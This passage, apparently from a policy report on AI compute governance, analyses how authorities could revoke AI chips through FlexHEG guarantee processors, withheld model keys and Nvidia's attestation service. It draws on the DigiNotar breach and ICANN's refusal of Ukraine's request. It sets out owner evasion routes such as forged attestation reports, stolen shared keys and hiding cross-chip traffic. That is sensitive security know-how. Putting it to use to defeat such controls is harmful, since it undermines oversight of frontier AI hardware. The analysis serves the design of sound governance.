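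*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls a guarantee processor in this position an interlock. It can treat the AI chip as a black box, which suits a system meant for chips from several manufacturers. But it has to keep up with the chip's traffic. An H100 exchanges about 900 gigabytes a second with nearby chips over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, and about 128 gigabytes a second over the path to the wider data-centre network. The paper estimates that encrypting all the NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting the network traffic would take about 0.5%.

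The lower figure is one reason to put the interlock in the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Modern cards already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and Amazon uses its own version to keep its cloud customers' workloads apart. An operator could install a FlexHEG card without waiting for a new generation of AI chips. *Technical Options* estimates that deployment could take two to four years if it goes smoothly, compared with 3.7 to 7.9 years for new chips with built-in guarantee processors to displace older ones in frontier AI development. The drawback is that a network card handles only data that leaves the server, so the chips inside, often eight of them, could keep exchanging data freely after a revocation.

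### Joining and leaving a cluster

To train a model together, FlexHEG devices first have to form an encrypted cluster:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others, using each chip's unique identifier.
2. Each guarantee processor works out which chips it has to send data to.
3. It obtains those chips' public keys. In the central version, it asks an outside authority, which returns the keys with an approval certificate. In the decentralised version, it looks them up in a table stored on the device.
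4. It generates a session key, a temporary random secret for encrypting its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it out.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session key and can check that the sender has approval too.
7. The recipients use the session keys to decrypt the data that follows.

A chip without approval receives no session keys, so it cannot read the data even if its owner plugs it into the right cable.

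The central version lets the authority decide on each cluster as it forms, and the certificate can limit bandwidth or expire after a set time. This version also requires operators to report a cluster's layout before they start work. *Technical Options* presents this as useful transparency between states, but a company might object that the layout reveals the size and timing of its training runs.

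The decentralised version has no central server to fail or to collect this information. The manufacturer would normally supply the table of keys, and if several parties monitored production, each could publish its own table for outsiders to compare. Revocation is harder, because somebody has to issue a new table without the revoked chip's key and all the chip's neighbours have to load it. The neighbours usually have the same owner as the revoked chip, and that owner has little reason to cooperate, so the old table would need to expire.

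The seven steps cover adding a chip to a cluster but not removing one. Cancelling the chip's approval is not enough, because each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients. The removed chip would still have the session keys of every chip that had been sending it data, and could keep reading their traffic. To shut it out, those senders have to generate new session keys and send them to their remaining recipients. In a cluster of 1,024 chips that all communicate directly, removing one chip would require 1,023 new keys, each sent to 1,022 recipients, or just over a million deliveries. Each chip would only have to perform about a thousand encryptions, but a working system would need a step for replacing the keys.

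Sharing session keys also increases the damage from a break-in. An attacker who compromises one guarantee processor can read the data from all the chips that send to it and forge messages in their names. *Technical Options* suggests that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a fingerprint of what they have sent. That would expose forgeries but would not stop the attacker from reading the data.

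### Fixed sets of chips

RAND's 2024 report proposed a simpler arrangement called a fixed set. As Ansari describes it, a chip could exchange data at high bandwidth only with a preauthorised group of chips, or pod, and would have a much slower connection to any chip outside it. NVLink already provides the fast connections inside a pod, but the restriction on outside connections does not yet exist. One proposal, which grew out of a request for comment by the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, would limit traffic outside the pod to less than one gigabyte a second, about 1/900 of an H100's NVLink speed.

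*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes two ways to limit which chips can connect to each other. Each chip could carry a list of the chips it may connect to, or each pair of chips could need permission from a "governor", by default the company that sells them. A list that nobody can change after manufacture would cap cluster size from the start, but it couldn't be used to cut a chip off later. With pairwise permission, the governor could cut off a single chip by refusing to renew its connections. FlexHEG's encrypted links could support either method.

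Data centres could also limit clusters without keys, by using slow cables or keeping pods physically apart. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* says this would be quicker to introduce than new chips, but inspectors would have to make sure that nobody changes the cables after an inspection. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests selling chips in fixed sets to make them less useful in restricted regions. A smuggler would then need a complete set, because chips from different sets would work together only slowly.

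### Withholding the key to a model

A developer can send a model's weights in encrypted form to other companies, which can then run the model on their own chips without seeing the weights. Whether the developer can later withdraw access depends on where the decryption key is kept.

In the FlexHEG papers' "controlled deployment", the developer encrypts the model for particular devices, which run it only with agreed safeguards. If a chip can decrypt the model with its own private key alone, revoking its certificate later would not end its access. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a state with a leading model could use this permanence to reassure a rival, by giving it irrevocable, private use of the model on the rival's own devices without letting it copy or modify the weights.

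To make access to a model revocable, the developer can keep its decryption key in a networked HSM. The customer downloads the encrypted model, and the chip sends the HSM's service an attestation that includes a fresh public key. If the chip's certificate is valid and the developer has approved the chip's software, the HSM encrypts the decryption key with that public key, so only this chip can read the reply. A revoked chip gets no key, even if its owner has the encrypted model.

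The HSM cannot take back a key once it has released it, so the check on the software is as important as the check on the chip. The developer might approve only software that keeps the key in protected memory and deletes it after 24 hours. The chip would then have to request the key again each day, and a revocation would take effect within a day. If the software saved the key permanently, one successful request would give the chip permanent access to the key. An attacker who can fake the attestation can get around both checks.

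The Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, a start-up, demonstrated a related system in 2023. *FLI Response to BIS* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) describes it as a lease between an AI custodian and a borrower. The custodian owns a model and lets the borrower run it on the borrower's own computers, but does not trust the borrower with the weights. The model ran inside an enclave, a protected part of the processor that the computer's owner cannot read. The custodian received reliable reports of how much the borrower used the model and had an off-switch that the borrower could not remove.

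The demonstration used Intel's general-purpose processors, although the institute expected a version for AI chips to work too. Chaudhry and Klein acknowledge that it was not necessarily ready for use because of its performance and some unresolved hardware attacks. It is evidence that a developer can build a revocable lease with existing technology, but it gives little indication of how long such a lease would withstand a borrower determined to keep the model.

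A regulator, rather than the developer, could hold the decryption key. *Toward a Global Regime* calls this model locking. The chips would encrypt the weights during training, and the regulator would release the key for wider use only after assessing the model's risks. The developer could still test the model on authorised chips, so it could also misuse the model internally. Locking would mainly delay the model's release and make theft less useful.

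Encryption has a further weakness. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that an attacker would have to compromise many devices to evade limits on developing AI, but may need only one to extract a powerful model. They suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If a factory had produced 1,000 compromised devices, the tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one. If it had produced only one, the chance would be 0.1%. Random testing can therefore do much more to protect limits on clusters than to keep a model secret. Revoking the chip does not recover weights that someone has already extracted.

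### Refusing updates and online services

A manufacturer can also stop supplying updates to revoked chips. Signing updates isn't enough to keep them from revoked chips, because a signature only proves where an update came from. If every chip of the same type accepts the same file, the owner of a revoked chip can get a copy from another customer. The manufacturer could encrypt updates for approved devices, but a single leak could defeat this too. *Technical Options* raises the same concern about secret firmware, which attackers would need to obtain only once, perhaps from one rogue employee, to use on all their devices.

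Withholding security updates could also backfire, because the revoked chips would keep any flaw in the guarantee processor. It would also shut the chips down completely under the FlexHEG rule that blocks a chip after about three months without an update. A manufacturer that wanted a milder sanction could keep sending security fixes and withhold only performance improvements.

Cloud companies can suspend a customer's account, limit the number of AI chips it rents or refuse to run an unlicensed model, and Ansari classes these controls as currently deployable. A customer can avoid them by moving to a provider in a country with weaker rules, or by using its own chips, which the cloud company does not control. Refusing service therefore works much better against somebody who rents computing power than against the owner of a revoked chip, who loses only the online services that the chip depends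 on.

### An example with 1,024 chips

Suppose a company has 1,024 H100s in 128 eight-chip servers. Each chip has its own FlexHEG enclosure and needs a new approval every midnight to communicate with the others. The approved software keeps model keys only in memory and loses them when the chip restarts. At 6 a.m. the authority revokes the 64 chips in eight of the servers.

| What the 64 chips lose | When they lose it | What they can still use |
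|---|---|---|
| Keys to encrypted models | From 6 a.m., when they next ask for one | Models already decrypted, until the chip restarts |
| Cloud services that check certificates | At the next check after 6 a.m. | Services that do not check |
| New updates | At the next release | The firmware already installed |
| Links to other chips | At midnight, 18 hours after the decision | Jobs that fit on one chip |

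The authority cannot count on cutting the links sooner, because the owner could block an order telling the other 960 chips to disconnect from the 64 immediately.

At midnight the 960 chips receive new approvals and exchange new session keys. Any training job that uses all 1,024 chips stops, and the operator has to restart it from the last saved copy. With about 94% of the chips, a job that had 30 days left would take 32.

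The disruption could be much greater if the 64 chips were spread across 64 servers. Training software often treats the eight chips in a server as one unit, so the operator might have to take all 64 servers out of the job. That would remove half the cluster, including 448 chips that the authority had not revoked. To limit the harm to other work, the authority therefore needs to know how the operator has arranged the chips.

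Each of the 64 chips can still run a fairly large model alone. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 30 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes, so each chip could run its own copy. A chip that has already decrypted a confidential model can keep using it until the next restart, and it can use a model with public weights indefinitely.

Models that need several chips would stop at midnight if each chip had its own enclosure. *Technical Options* considers enclosures around anything from a single chip to a whole rack. If one enclosure surrounded each server, the eight chips inside could keep communicating and run a model about eight times as large as a single chip could.

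Losing the links would make little difference to the 64 chips' ability to train a frontier model. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second each, they would need more than 12 years to reach the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations even if they stayed connected. All 1,024 chips together would need about nine months. Cutting links does most to prevent dangerous training when the authority revokes thousands of chips at once. For a smaller group of chips, it mainly limits the size of the models they can run.

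### The advantages of a milder sanction

If the authority revokes a chip by mistake, it can issue a new approval, and the other chips will accept that chip again at the next key exchange. The owner loses some training time but not the hardware, and can still use the chip for smaller jobs in the meantime. A hospital that runs a diagnostic model on one chip might not notice the revocation until it tried to load a new model or restart the old one.

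Because an approval can limit bandwidth and time, the authority can also apply the sanction in stages. It could first slow a cluster's connections, then reduce the number of chips in the cluster, and cut the links completely only if the owner still did not comply.

An outage at the approval service would do less damage than one in a system of one-day operating licences. In the example, all 1,024 chips would lose their links by the following midnight and large training jobs would stop, but every chip could still work alone.

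Petrie and colleagues would make some of this protection permanent through a fixed baseline ruleset of safe actions that a chip can take without a licence. The ruleset might allow any job on a sufficiently small cluster, or the running of particular models that authorities have signed as safe. They compare it to a bill of rights because it limits the power of whoever issues the licences. They also argue that restricting very small amounts of computing is largely futile, since a determined person can always find some unrestricted chips.

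A baseline that the authority cannot revoke is also hard to repair, since owners can decline an update that would close a loophole. Signing a model as permanently safe carries a similar risk, because people may discover dangerous uses long after its release. The baseline also requires the guarantee processor to check how much data leaves a small cluster, because otherwise an owner could divide a large cluster into many small ones and reconnect them.

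A milder sanction may also be easier to abuse. An authority would probably hesitate to shut down a university's chips over a minor dispute, but might be more willing to slow their connections. Because a mistake would do less harm, the authority has less reason to be sure before acting.

### Training over slow links

The case for cutting or slowing links assumes that training needs fast links. In conventional training, each chip works on part of the data, and the chips combine their results after every step. Newer methods let groups of chips train separate copies of a model for many steps before combining the changes. According to *Toward a Global Regime*, researchers at Google DeepMind achieved comparable performance with about a hundredth of the bandwidth that large-scale training previously required. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across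 several continents over ordinary internet connections.

How much a limit of one gigabyte a second slows training depends on how often the chips exchange weights. The weights of a 10-billion-parameter model take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each, so sending them once takes 20 seconds. If each training step takes five seconds and the chips exchange a full set of weights after every step, they wait 80% of the time. If they exchange them after every hundred steps, they wait for 20 seconds in every 520, or about 4% of the time.

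Full exclusion from a cluster is harder to evade than a bandwidth limit, because the guarantee processors do not exchange keys with a revoked chip. But an isolated chip still has to take in data and produce results, so its owner could disguise another chip's results as ordinary input. *Technical Options* suggests delaying outside data by a few seconds to make this less practical. In the example above, a five-second delay every hundred steps would add only about 1% to the training time.

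Limiting the amount of unexplained data looks more promising. The same paper proposes letting small amounts in without delay but keeping a running total. A person chatting with a model sends a few kilobytes at a time, while the chips in the example exchange 20 gigabytes about every nine minutes. Hiding that much data among users' questions would be difficult, although compression would reduce the amount.

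Some systems need even less communication, such as a mixture of experts, which contains several neural networks, each trained to handle a different kind of input. Petrie and colleagues warn that if developers train the networks separately, a guarantee processor has no simple way to distinguish a complete model from one part of a larger system. They expect smaller parts to limit the whole system's capabilities, so a cap on cluster size would still have some effect if regulators set it low enough to account for separately trained parts.

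Ansari found no quantitative analysis of how much bandwidth would prevent frontier training while still allowing legitimate scientific computing, and rates networking restrictions built into chips as speculative. *Toward a Global Regime* recommends fixed sets only in combination with measures that track or limit total computation over time. That seems right, because a limit on links alone would work best against developers who keep using today's communication-heavy methods, and an owner whose keys had been revoked would have a strong reason to change methods.

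### Models and chips beyond the authority's reach

Withholding a decryption key has no effect on an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run them. Revocation might barely affect a smuggler who runs a good open model on a few dozen chips, but it would badly hurt a company that needs the newest confidential models and thousands of connected chips.

Models can also leave the system after training. If developers are allowed to export unencrypted weights from FlexHEG devices, other people can train the models further or combine them into a more capable system on ordinary chips. Petrie and colleagues think the gain would probably not exceed that from a tenfold increase in computing power, so regulators could allow for it by setting lower thresholds for exported models.

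Keeping a model locked also becomes less valuable over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models what happens after a developer first demonstrates a new capability. Better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge reduce the cost of reproducing it, so more people and organisations have an incentive to acquire it. A chip whose key has been revoked may lose access to the original model and later run a copycat with similar abilities. Revocation would then have given people time to prepare for the capability's spread, and how much time would depend on how fast the cost fell.

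Chips without a guarantee processor can run without approvals. Aarne and Petrie expect evaders to manufacture such chips secretly or to stockpile ones they can buy legally. They propose a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, with national intelligence agencies looking for anything missing from it. Small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably go undetected, but they argue the system could still govern the most powerful models because those need so many chips.

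A large state can openly build its own alternative. In December 2025 the United States decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, partly to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Tang and Tran (2026) judge in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but do not appear to be changing China's push to develop its own AI hardware and software. Chips that a foreign authority could cut off from their clusters would give China another reason to develop its own.

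## Nvidia's attestation service: a revocation system already in use

Nvidia already runs a system that can bar a chip from confidential work while leaving it able to compute. The system covers Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), including the H100. Nvidia built it to protect customers' data, but it can serve the same purpose as proposed schemes that withhold a model's decryption key from a revoked chip.

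The system supports confidential computing, in which a processor isolates or encrypts software and data so that the machine's operator cannot read them. Nvidia (2026) defines three online services for this purpose in its product terms. The first publishes reference values, which are fingerprints of approved firmware and approved drivers (the software through which a computer controls its GPU). The second reports whether Nvidia's certificates are still valid. The third, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), compares a GPU's report with the reference values and returns a signed pass or fail.

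### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a hospital rents an H100 from a cloud company to analyse patient records. The hospital's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the server's main processor (CPU) hides from the cloud company. Before sending any records to the GPU, the software checks it:

1. The software generates a 32-byte nonce and passes it to the GPU.
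2. The GPU takes fingerprints of its fuses, its start-up firmware and the firmware that the driver has loaded, and puts them in a report with the nonce.
3. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key, which it has certified with the identity key that Nvidia fused in at the factory.
4. The software sends NRAS the report and a chain of five certificates that leads back to Nvidia's root key.
5. NRAS checks the signature, the nonce and the chain.
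6. NRAS fetches the reference values for the GPU's versions of the driver and start-up firmware, checks Nvidia's signatures on them and compares them with the fingerprints in the report.
7. NRAS asks the status server whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the GPU's chain or in the two chains behind the reference values.
8. If everything passes, NRAS returns a signed token. The hospital's software compares the token with the hospital's own policy and then sends the records.

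Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the separate results that a token can contain, such as whether secure boot was on and debugging was off. The hospital can therefore set stricter conditions than those required for Nvidia's overall pass.

A genuine GPU can fail these checks. Nvidia repairs some GPUs of the H100's generation by blowing fuses that permanently disable faulty memory channels. The repair changes the GPU's fingerprints, and five versions of the driver did not recognise the change as legitimate. Nvidia told customers to install a newer driver. Until they did, they could show Nvidia's notice to their security teams so that nobody mistook the failure for a breach. False alarms can be expensive because, as the Trusted Computing Group points out, a large AI supercomputer needs almost every component working and may sit idle if many fail.

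### What a "revoked" answer means

Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* gives different advice depending on what has failed:

| Reason for the failure | Nvidia's advice |
|---|---|
| Revoked certificate in the GPU's own chain | Stop using the device or software and get a replacement |
| Revoked certificate behind the reference values for a driver or start-up firmware | Switch to a version that Nvidia has not revoked |
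| Fingerprints that do not match the reference values | Check the GPU's mode and software versions, and replace the system if it still fails |
| No reply before the time limit | Check the connection to Nvidia's services |

If Nvidia revokes a driver version, every GPU running it fails attestation at once, but owners can recover by installing another version. Revoking one GPU's certificate affects only that GPU, but no software update will make it pass again. Nvidia can also give "certificate hold" as the reason for a revocation, and the attestation results then include a warning. In the general certificate standard, a hold is a suspension that the certificate authority can lift.

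NRAS gives an error code and no results if the status server returns "revoked" or "unknown", or if NRAS cannot reach it. A customer's system therefore fails closed if the customer requires a signed pass.

The status server's signing key is another weak point. In the Nvidia sample answer mentioned earlier, the server's certificate was valid for three years, until 31 October 2026. It also carried a standard marking that exempts it from revocation checks, because a verifier would otherwise have to ask the server about its own certificate. Anyone who stole the key and intercepted customers' queries could have answered "good" for revoked certificates until the server's certificate expired.

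### A working GPU that fails attestation

Revocation changes Nvidia's records and sends nothing to the GPU. The owner can ignore the advice to replace it and keep training models or running open-weight ones. A customer who rents the GPU and never asks for an attestation would notice no difference.

The owner of a revoked GPU does lose any customer who demands an attestation. Unmitigated Risk, a computer security blog, describes a reference design Nvidia published in March 2026, in which a key server releases a model's decryption keys only after attestation succeeds. A company that follows this design would withhold its model from a revoked GPU without any instruction from Nvidia.

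Other customers may set up their systems so that revocation has no effect. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation by the Greek security company CENSUS, compares two ways to unlock an encrypted disk. The virtual machine can request the key from an outside server each time it starts, or it can generate the key itself and lock it to its own software. As with the keys to models, the customer can withdraw access later only if the outside server holds the key, and a key locked to the machine's software stays usable even after a break-in.

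The harm a revocation does therefore depends on how many customers check attestations. Unmitigated Risk cites a December 2025 survey by the research firm IDC in which 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing, but 84% named checking attestations as their greatest difficulty.

The effect on the largest models also depends on whether the protection can cover several GPUs working together. When CENSUS published its evaluation in April 2025, the H100's design allowed for encrypted transfers between GPUs, but Nvidia's driver and firmware did not yet support them. Nvidia has since extended its tools to groups of GPUs. The latest version of its attestation results has an optional field that identifies the links between GPUs and the switches that connect them, and Nvidia publishes manuals for a separate multi-GPU toolkit, PPCIE.

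Checking which switches a GPU is connected to does not by itself prove that the traffic between GPUs is encrypted. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) still lists as a challenge that frontier models are too large to fit in a single protected environment. As support for models spread across several GPUs improves, revocation could affect larger models. It could also affect more hardware. A model's owner would presumably want every GPU in a group to pass attestation, so one revoked GPU could disqualify the other seven in its server.

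### The rules Nvidia has published

Nvidia opposes building kill switches into its chips, but it is already a revoking authority for everyone who relies on these checks. Nvidia says its website for device certificates has a section for certificate policies, which certificate authorities normally use to state when they will revoke a certificate. Its product terms for confidential computing, revised in September 2026, list no grounds for revoking a GPU's certificate and no way to appeal. According to the troubleshooting guide, users can report unresolved problems on the software's issue tracker, but this is a support channel and gives the owner no right to a review.

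The product terms do set rules for how customers must handle revocations. A cloud company that stores Nvidia's answers and passes them on must promptly tell its own customers about any revocation and how to fix the resulting security problem. It must also publish how often it refreshes its stored answers, and it may not stop its customers from checking directly with Nvidia. These rules make it harder for a cloud company to hide a revocation, but they don't help an owner who thinks Nvidia made a mistake.

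Nvidia can also withdraw access to the service without revoking any GPU. Under the main software agreement, which Nvidia (2026) revised in May, a customer normally has 30 days to correct a fixable breach. Nvidia can also end the agreement by written notice, with no correction period, if it reasonably judges this necessary to comply with laws or regulations. A new export rule could make it necessary. If Nvidia ended its agreement with the operator of a key server, all the GPUs that the server checks could lose access to their models, although their certificates would still be valid.

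Nvidia can also identify the customers who send queries. It announced that from 15 August 2025 it would require access keys tied to an account and slow down requests without them. The product terms allow Nvidia to collect the customer's internet address and the GPU's identity.

Nvidia's service agreement with paying customers sets a target of 99% availability each month, which permits about seven hours of downtime in a 30-day month (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia does not count outages under 15 minutes or those caused by maintenance, cyberattacks or suspensions that the agreement permits. If it misses the target, the customer's only remedy is a credit that extends the subscription by the length of the interruption. A company whose 1,000 GPUs stood idle during a ten-hour outage would receive ten more hours of the attestation service. Nvidia measures availability by whether the service responds, so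 a prompt but mistaken "revoked" would not count as downtime. The free version for researchers has no such guarantee, and Nvidia (2025) does not allow its use in production.

Customers can rely less on Nvidia's servers, though they still depend on its decisions. Intel offers a local verifier that replaces the call to NRAS but still gets its reference values and certificate statuses from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, software that stores both kinds of data on the customer's premises and suits sites with no outside connection. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use it.

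Switching to a different certificate authority is not always possible. Some of Nvidia's equipment has a separate security chip outside the GPU, and Nvidia does not support attestation certificates from other certificate authorities for these chips. Caliptra's design is more flexible in this respect because it has a separate owner identity.

### The CENSUS evaluation on Google Cloud

CENSUS examined whether a customer could verify a whole server, both its CPU and its GPU. The team used early-access Google Cloud machines with H100s and Intel CPUs. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protected the virtual machine. CENSUS checked the CPU's reports through Intel's online appraisal service and also by hand, with certificates from Intel's public server. It used NRAS for the GPU.

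Intel also offered a combined check of the CPU and GPU, but it did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS linked the two reports itself. The virtual machine created a certificate for its network connection and put the certificate's fingerprint in the CPU's signed report. The customer's software checked that report and then requested the GPU's attestation over a connection that used the same certificate. Without this link, the customer could receive a genuine CPU report from one machine and a genuine GPU report from another.

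The main attestation steps worked as intended. CENSUS also used the published source code to rebuild the Intel program that signs the CPU's reports, and the fingerprint of the result matched that of Intel's own copy. An outsider can therefore confirm that Intel's copy contains only the published code.

CENSUS could not do the same for two other programs that customers have to trust. Intel provided no way to rebuild the TDX module, which isolates virtual machines, and Google did not publish the source code of the firmware that starts them. Customers can check that the programs' fingerprints match the expected values, but they have to rely on the suppliers' account of what the programs do.

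A greater concern for governance is that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a CPU's attestation key. Intel could therefore alter a report and sign it again, and the certificate chain would still be valid. CENSUS considered this unlikely, but customers could not detect such a forgery from the signatures. A state that relied on foreign chips might not accept that risk. CENSUS also found a bug in Intel's appraisal service, though no sign of malice, and advised customers to check the service's answers against the original reports.

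The main gap on the GPU side was that the GPU's report covers the firmware the driver loads, but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted connection between the CPU and GPU while the GPU's report remained correct. The customer has to check the driver through the CPU's attestation, so the GPU's pass is only as reliable as that attestation.

CENSUS also could not divide the H100 among several customers, although the chip is designed for this. Its virtual machine crashed with driver version 565, which is newer than the version 550 specified in the deployment guide. If Nvidia had revoked its approval of version 550 before a stable replacement was ready, customers would have had to choose between a driver that failed attestation and one that crashed.

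After every restart, the virtual machine also had to set the GPU to "ready" before the GPU would accept work. This setting was the closest thing to an off-switch in the system CENSUS tested, but software inside the virtual machine controlled it, and the GPU's report did not include it. An owner who ran their own virtual machine could set the GPU to "ready" regardless of the response from Nvidia's status server.

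### Forged reports and honest chips

In 2025 researchers used cheap equipment and physical access to the machines to defeat the protections of several makers' processors. They obtained attestation keys from systems with Intel and AMD processors and demonstrated forged reports, according to Unmitigated Risk. This matters for Nvidia's service because, according to Intel's documentation, the protected part of the CPU establishes trust in a confidential GPU and manages the data passing between them. A customer who accepts a forged CPU report may send data to a machine with no protection, even if its GPU is genuine.

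A stolen key produces a valid signature, so the customer cannot distinguish a forged report from a genuine one. If the authority knows which chip the key came from, it can revoke that chip. But a thief has good reason to keep the chip's identity secret, and the authority may know only that the attack works on a certain type of chip. It can then either revoke every chip of that type, including those with honest owners, or leave them all valid and accept that some reports are forged.

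Suppose an authority has certified a million chips of one type and thieves have stolen the keys of ten. Revoking the whole type would stop the thieves from using those keys, but it would also shut out the 999,990 uncompromised chips. Their owners could regain access only by replacing the hardware, which would cost billions of dollars, so the authority would be under great pressure not to revoke. Unmitigated Risk notes that in 2022 some Intel systems with known flaws still had "trusted" status months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

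If software can fix the flaw, the authority does better to stop accepting the old version, because honest owners can then install the repair and pass again. An update helps less against a thief who can repeat a physical attack on the repaired chip, and it cannot change a key in the fuses. In March 2026 a researcher extracted such a key from Intel's Gemini Lake processor line. This kind of key encrypts each chip's individual keys, and according to CENSUS, Intel uses the same one in all processors of the same design. Unmitigated Risk describes the problem as impossible to patch. Revoking a single chip would do little against the theft of a key that so many chips share.

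The authority might find some forgeries by looking for unusual activity. Nvidia collects internet addresses and GPU identities, so it could notice if one GPU appeared to be in two countries at once or requested keys for far more work than it could perform. Local verifiers that use stored data would send Nvidia less of this information, and a thief could use each stolen key sparingly. Like random testing of finished devices, monitoring would probably work better against large-scale cheating than against the theft of a single model.

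Intel and AMD responded to the research by saying that such physical attacks are outside their threat model, the set of attacks they design these protections to resist. This is reasonable when the customer mainly fears remote hackers or other customers on the same server. A large cloud company guards its buildings and would lose business if its staff attacked the machines. But chip makers and cloud companies also promote confidential computing as protection from the cloud operator, who has physical access, so the response is not entirely satisfactory even for commercial use.

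The system is much weaker when the authority wants to restrict the chip's owner. A smuggler or a hostile state can work on the chip for years in a private laboratory, without having to get past guards or worry about losing customers. Intel's earlier protections for desktop computers also treated the machine's owner as the adversary, as Unmitigated Risk points out, but a successful attacker usually gained only one copy-protection key or one film. The weights of a frontier model are worth far more, and so is a working identity for a data centre full of revoked chips.

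Gloria Z is hopeful that commercial demand for privacy will pay for much of the technology that AI agreements need, but she considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest remaining problem. A government that wanted to use a service like Nvidia's against unwilling owners would need to inspect the chips and provide the physical security that the makers leave to the data centre. It could station inspectors at the sites or require sealed enclosures like those in the FlexHEG design, but neither would help with chips already smuggled out of its reach.

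## Web certificates: a hacked authority, a sanctioned country and the move to expiry

Nvidia's service has checked chips for only a few years, but web browsers have checked certificates since the 1990s. When a browser connects to a secure website, the server presents a certificate for its domain name. The browser follows the chain of signatures up to a root key on its list of trusted authorities. If this check fails, or the browser learns that the authority has revoked the certificate, it shows a warning or blocks the page. The server keeps running, like a GPU that fails attestation, but most visitors can no longer reach it.

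Any certificate authority that a browser trusts can normally vouch for any website, so a break-in at one small company can endanger people who have never heard of it.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

In the summer of 2011, intruders took over the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves certificates for other people's websites. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues investigated for the Dutch interior ministry and reported their findings in *Black Tulip* (2012). According to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*, the investigators found 531 false certificates, the first dated 10 July. The intruders had compromised every certificate server, including one that issued certificates for Dutch government services.

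One false certificate was for google.com. Attackers used it to redirect Iranian users to fake versions of Google's sites, which the users' browsers accepted because the certificate carried DigiNotar's genuine signature. The attack affected 298,140 internet addresses. The number of people is less certain, since a household can share one address and a phone can use several. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that such estimates come from the logs of DigiNotar's status server, which the victims' browsers had queried to check whether the certificate was still valid.

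Those checks did not protect anyone because the server normally answered "good" for any serial number it had no record of, including those of the intruders' certificates (Prins, 2011, in the investigation's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*). On 1 September DigiNotar changed the server to answer "revoked" for every number it did not recognise. CHIPS Alliance's advice that chip owners keep a list of accepted certificates follows the same principle of rejecting anything not on record.

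An HSM alone would not have stopped intruders who could request signatures through the certificate servers. Audits did not prevent the attack either. ENISA notes that an independent auditor had checked DigiNotar against a European standard every year.

DigiNotar discovered some of the false certificates but kept quiet about them until Google users came under attack, according to Dark Reading's *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor*. By then, revoking the false certificates one by one was not enough. Many of them were impossible to detect, according to De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)*, so browser makers rejected all the company's certificates, including those of its honest customers. They sent out software updates that removed DigiNotar from the list of trusted authorities or blocked it explicitly.

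The Dutch government, which depended on DigiNotar for its digital identity system, seized control of the company and warned residents that they could no longer trust the system. It also asked browser makers for time. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar had issued under the Dutch state's own root, but dropped the exemption within days. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week so officials could replace the certificates on government sites. During that week, Dutch users of Microsoft's software had less protection than users elsewhere. DigiNotar went bankrupt before the end of September.

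After a similar break-in, a chip authority could cancel the false licences and leave the rest valid if it had a complete record of the licences it had signed and the intruders could not alter that record. Without such a record, it would have to stop every chip or none, and stopping every chip would become harder as more hospitals and ministries came to rely on them.

### Ukraine's request and ICANN's refusal

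On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, to cut Russia off from the internet. The request came in a letter from Fedorov (2022), then Ukraine's deputy prime minister. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*, he asked ICANN to revoke the domain endings .ru, .рф and .su, arrange for the revocation of certificates for sites under them, and shut down the root servers in Russia, where searches for a website's address begin.

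ICANN refused within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that it had no authority to impose sanctions and that its job was to keep the workings of the internet out of politics. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* quotes him as writing that ICANN "has been built to ensure that the Internet works". He also argued that no single organisation could shut the internet down, according to The Independent's *Russia to remain on internet as authorities refuse Ukraine’s demand*. ICANN also had no power to grant part of the request, because it does not issue website certificates. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that Ukraine also asked RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, to act against Russia, and that RIPE NCC refused.

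An authority over AI chips would find it hard to refuse on the same grounds, because it would have the technical power to act and withdrawing permission would be part of its job. But it could have a narrow mandate, as ICANN does. Marby could turn down a sympathetic wartime request without judging its merits because punishment was not among ICANN's tasks. A chip authority whose rules listed the only permitted grounds for revocation could similarly refuse a government that asked it to disable a rival's chips for an unrelated reason.

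### Russian sites lose their certificates

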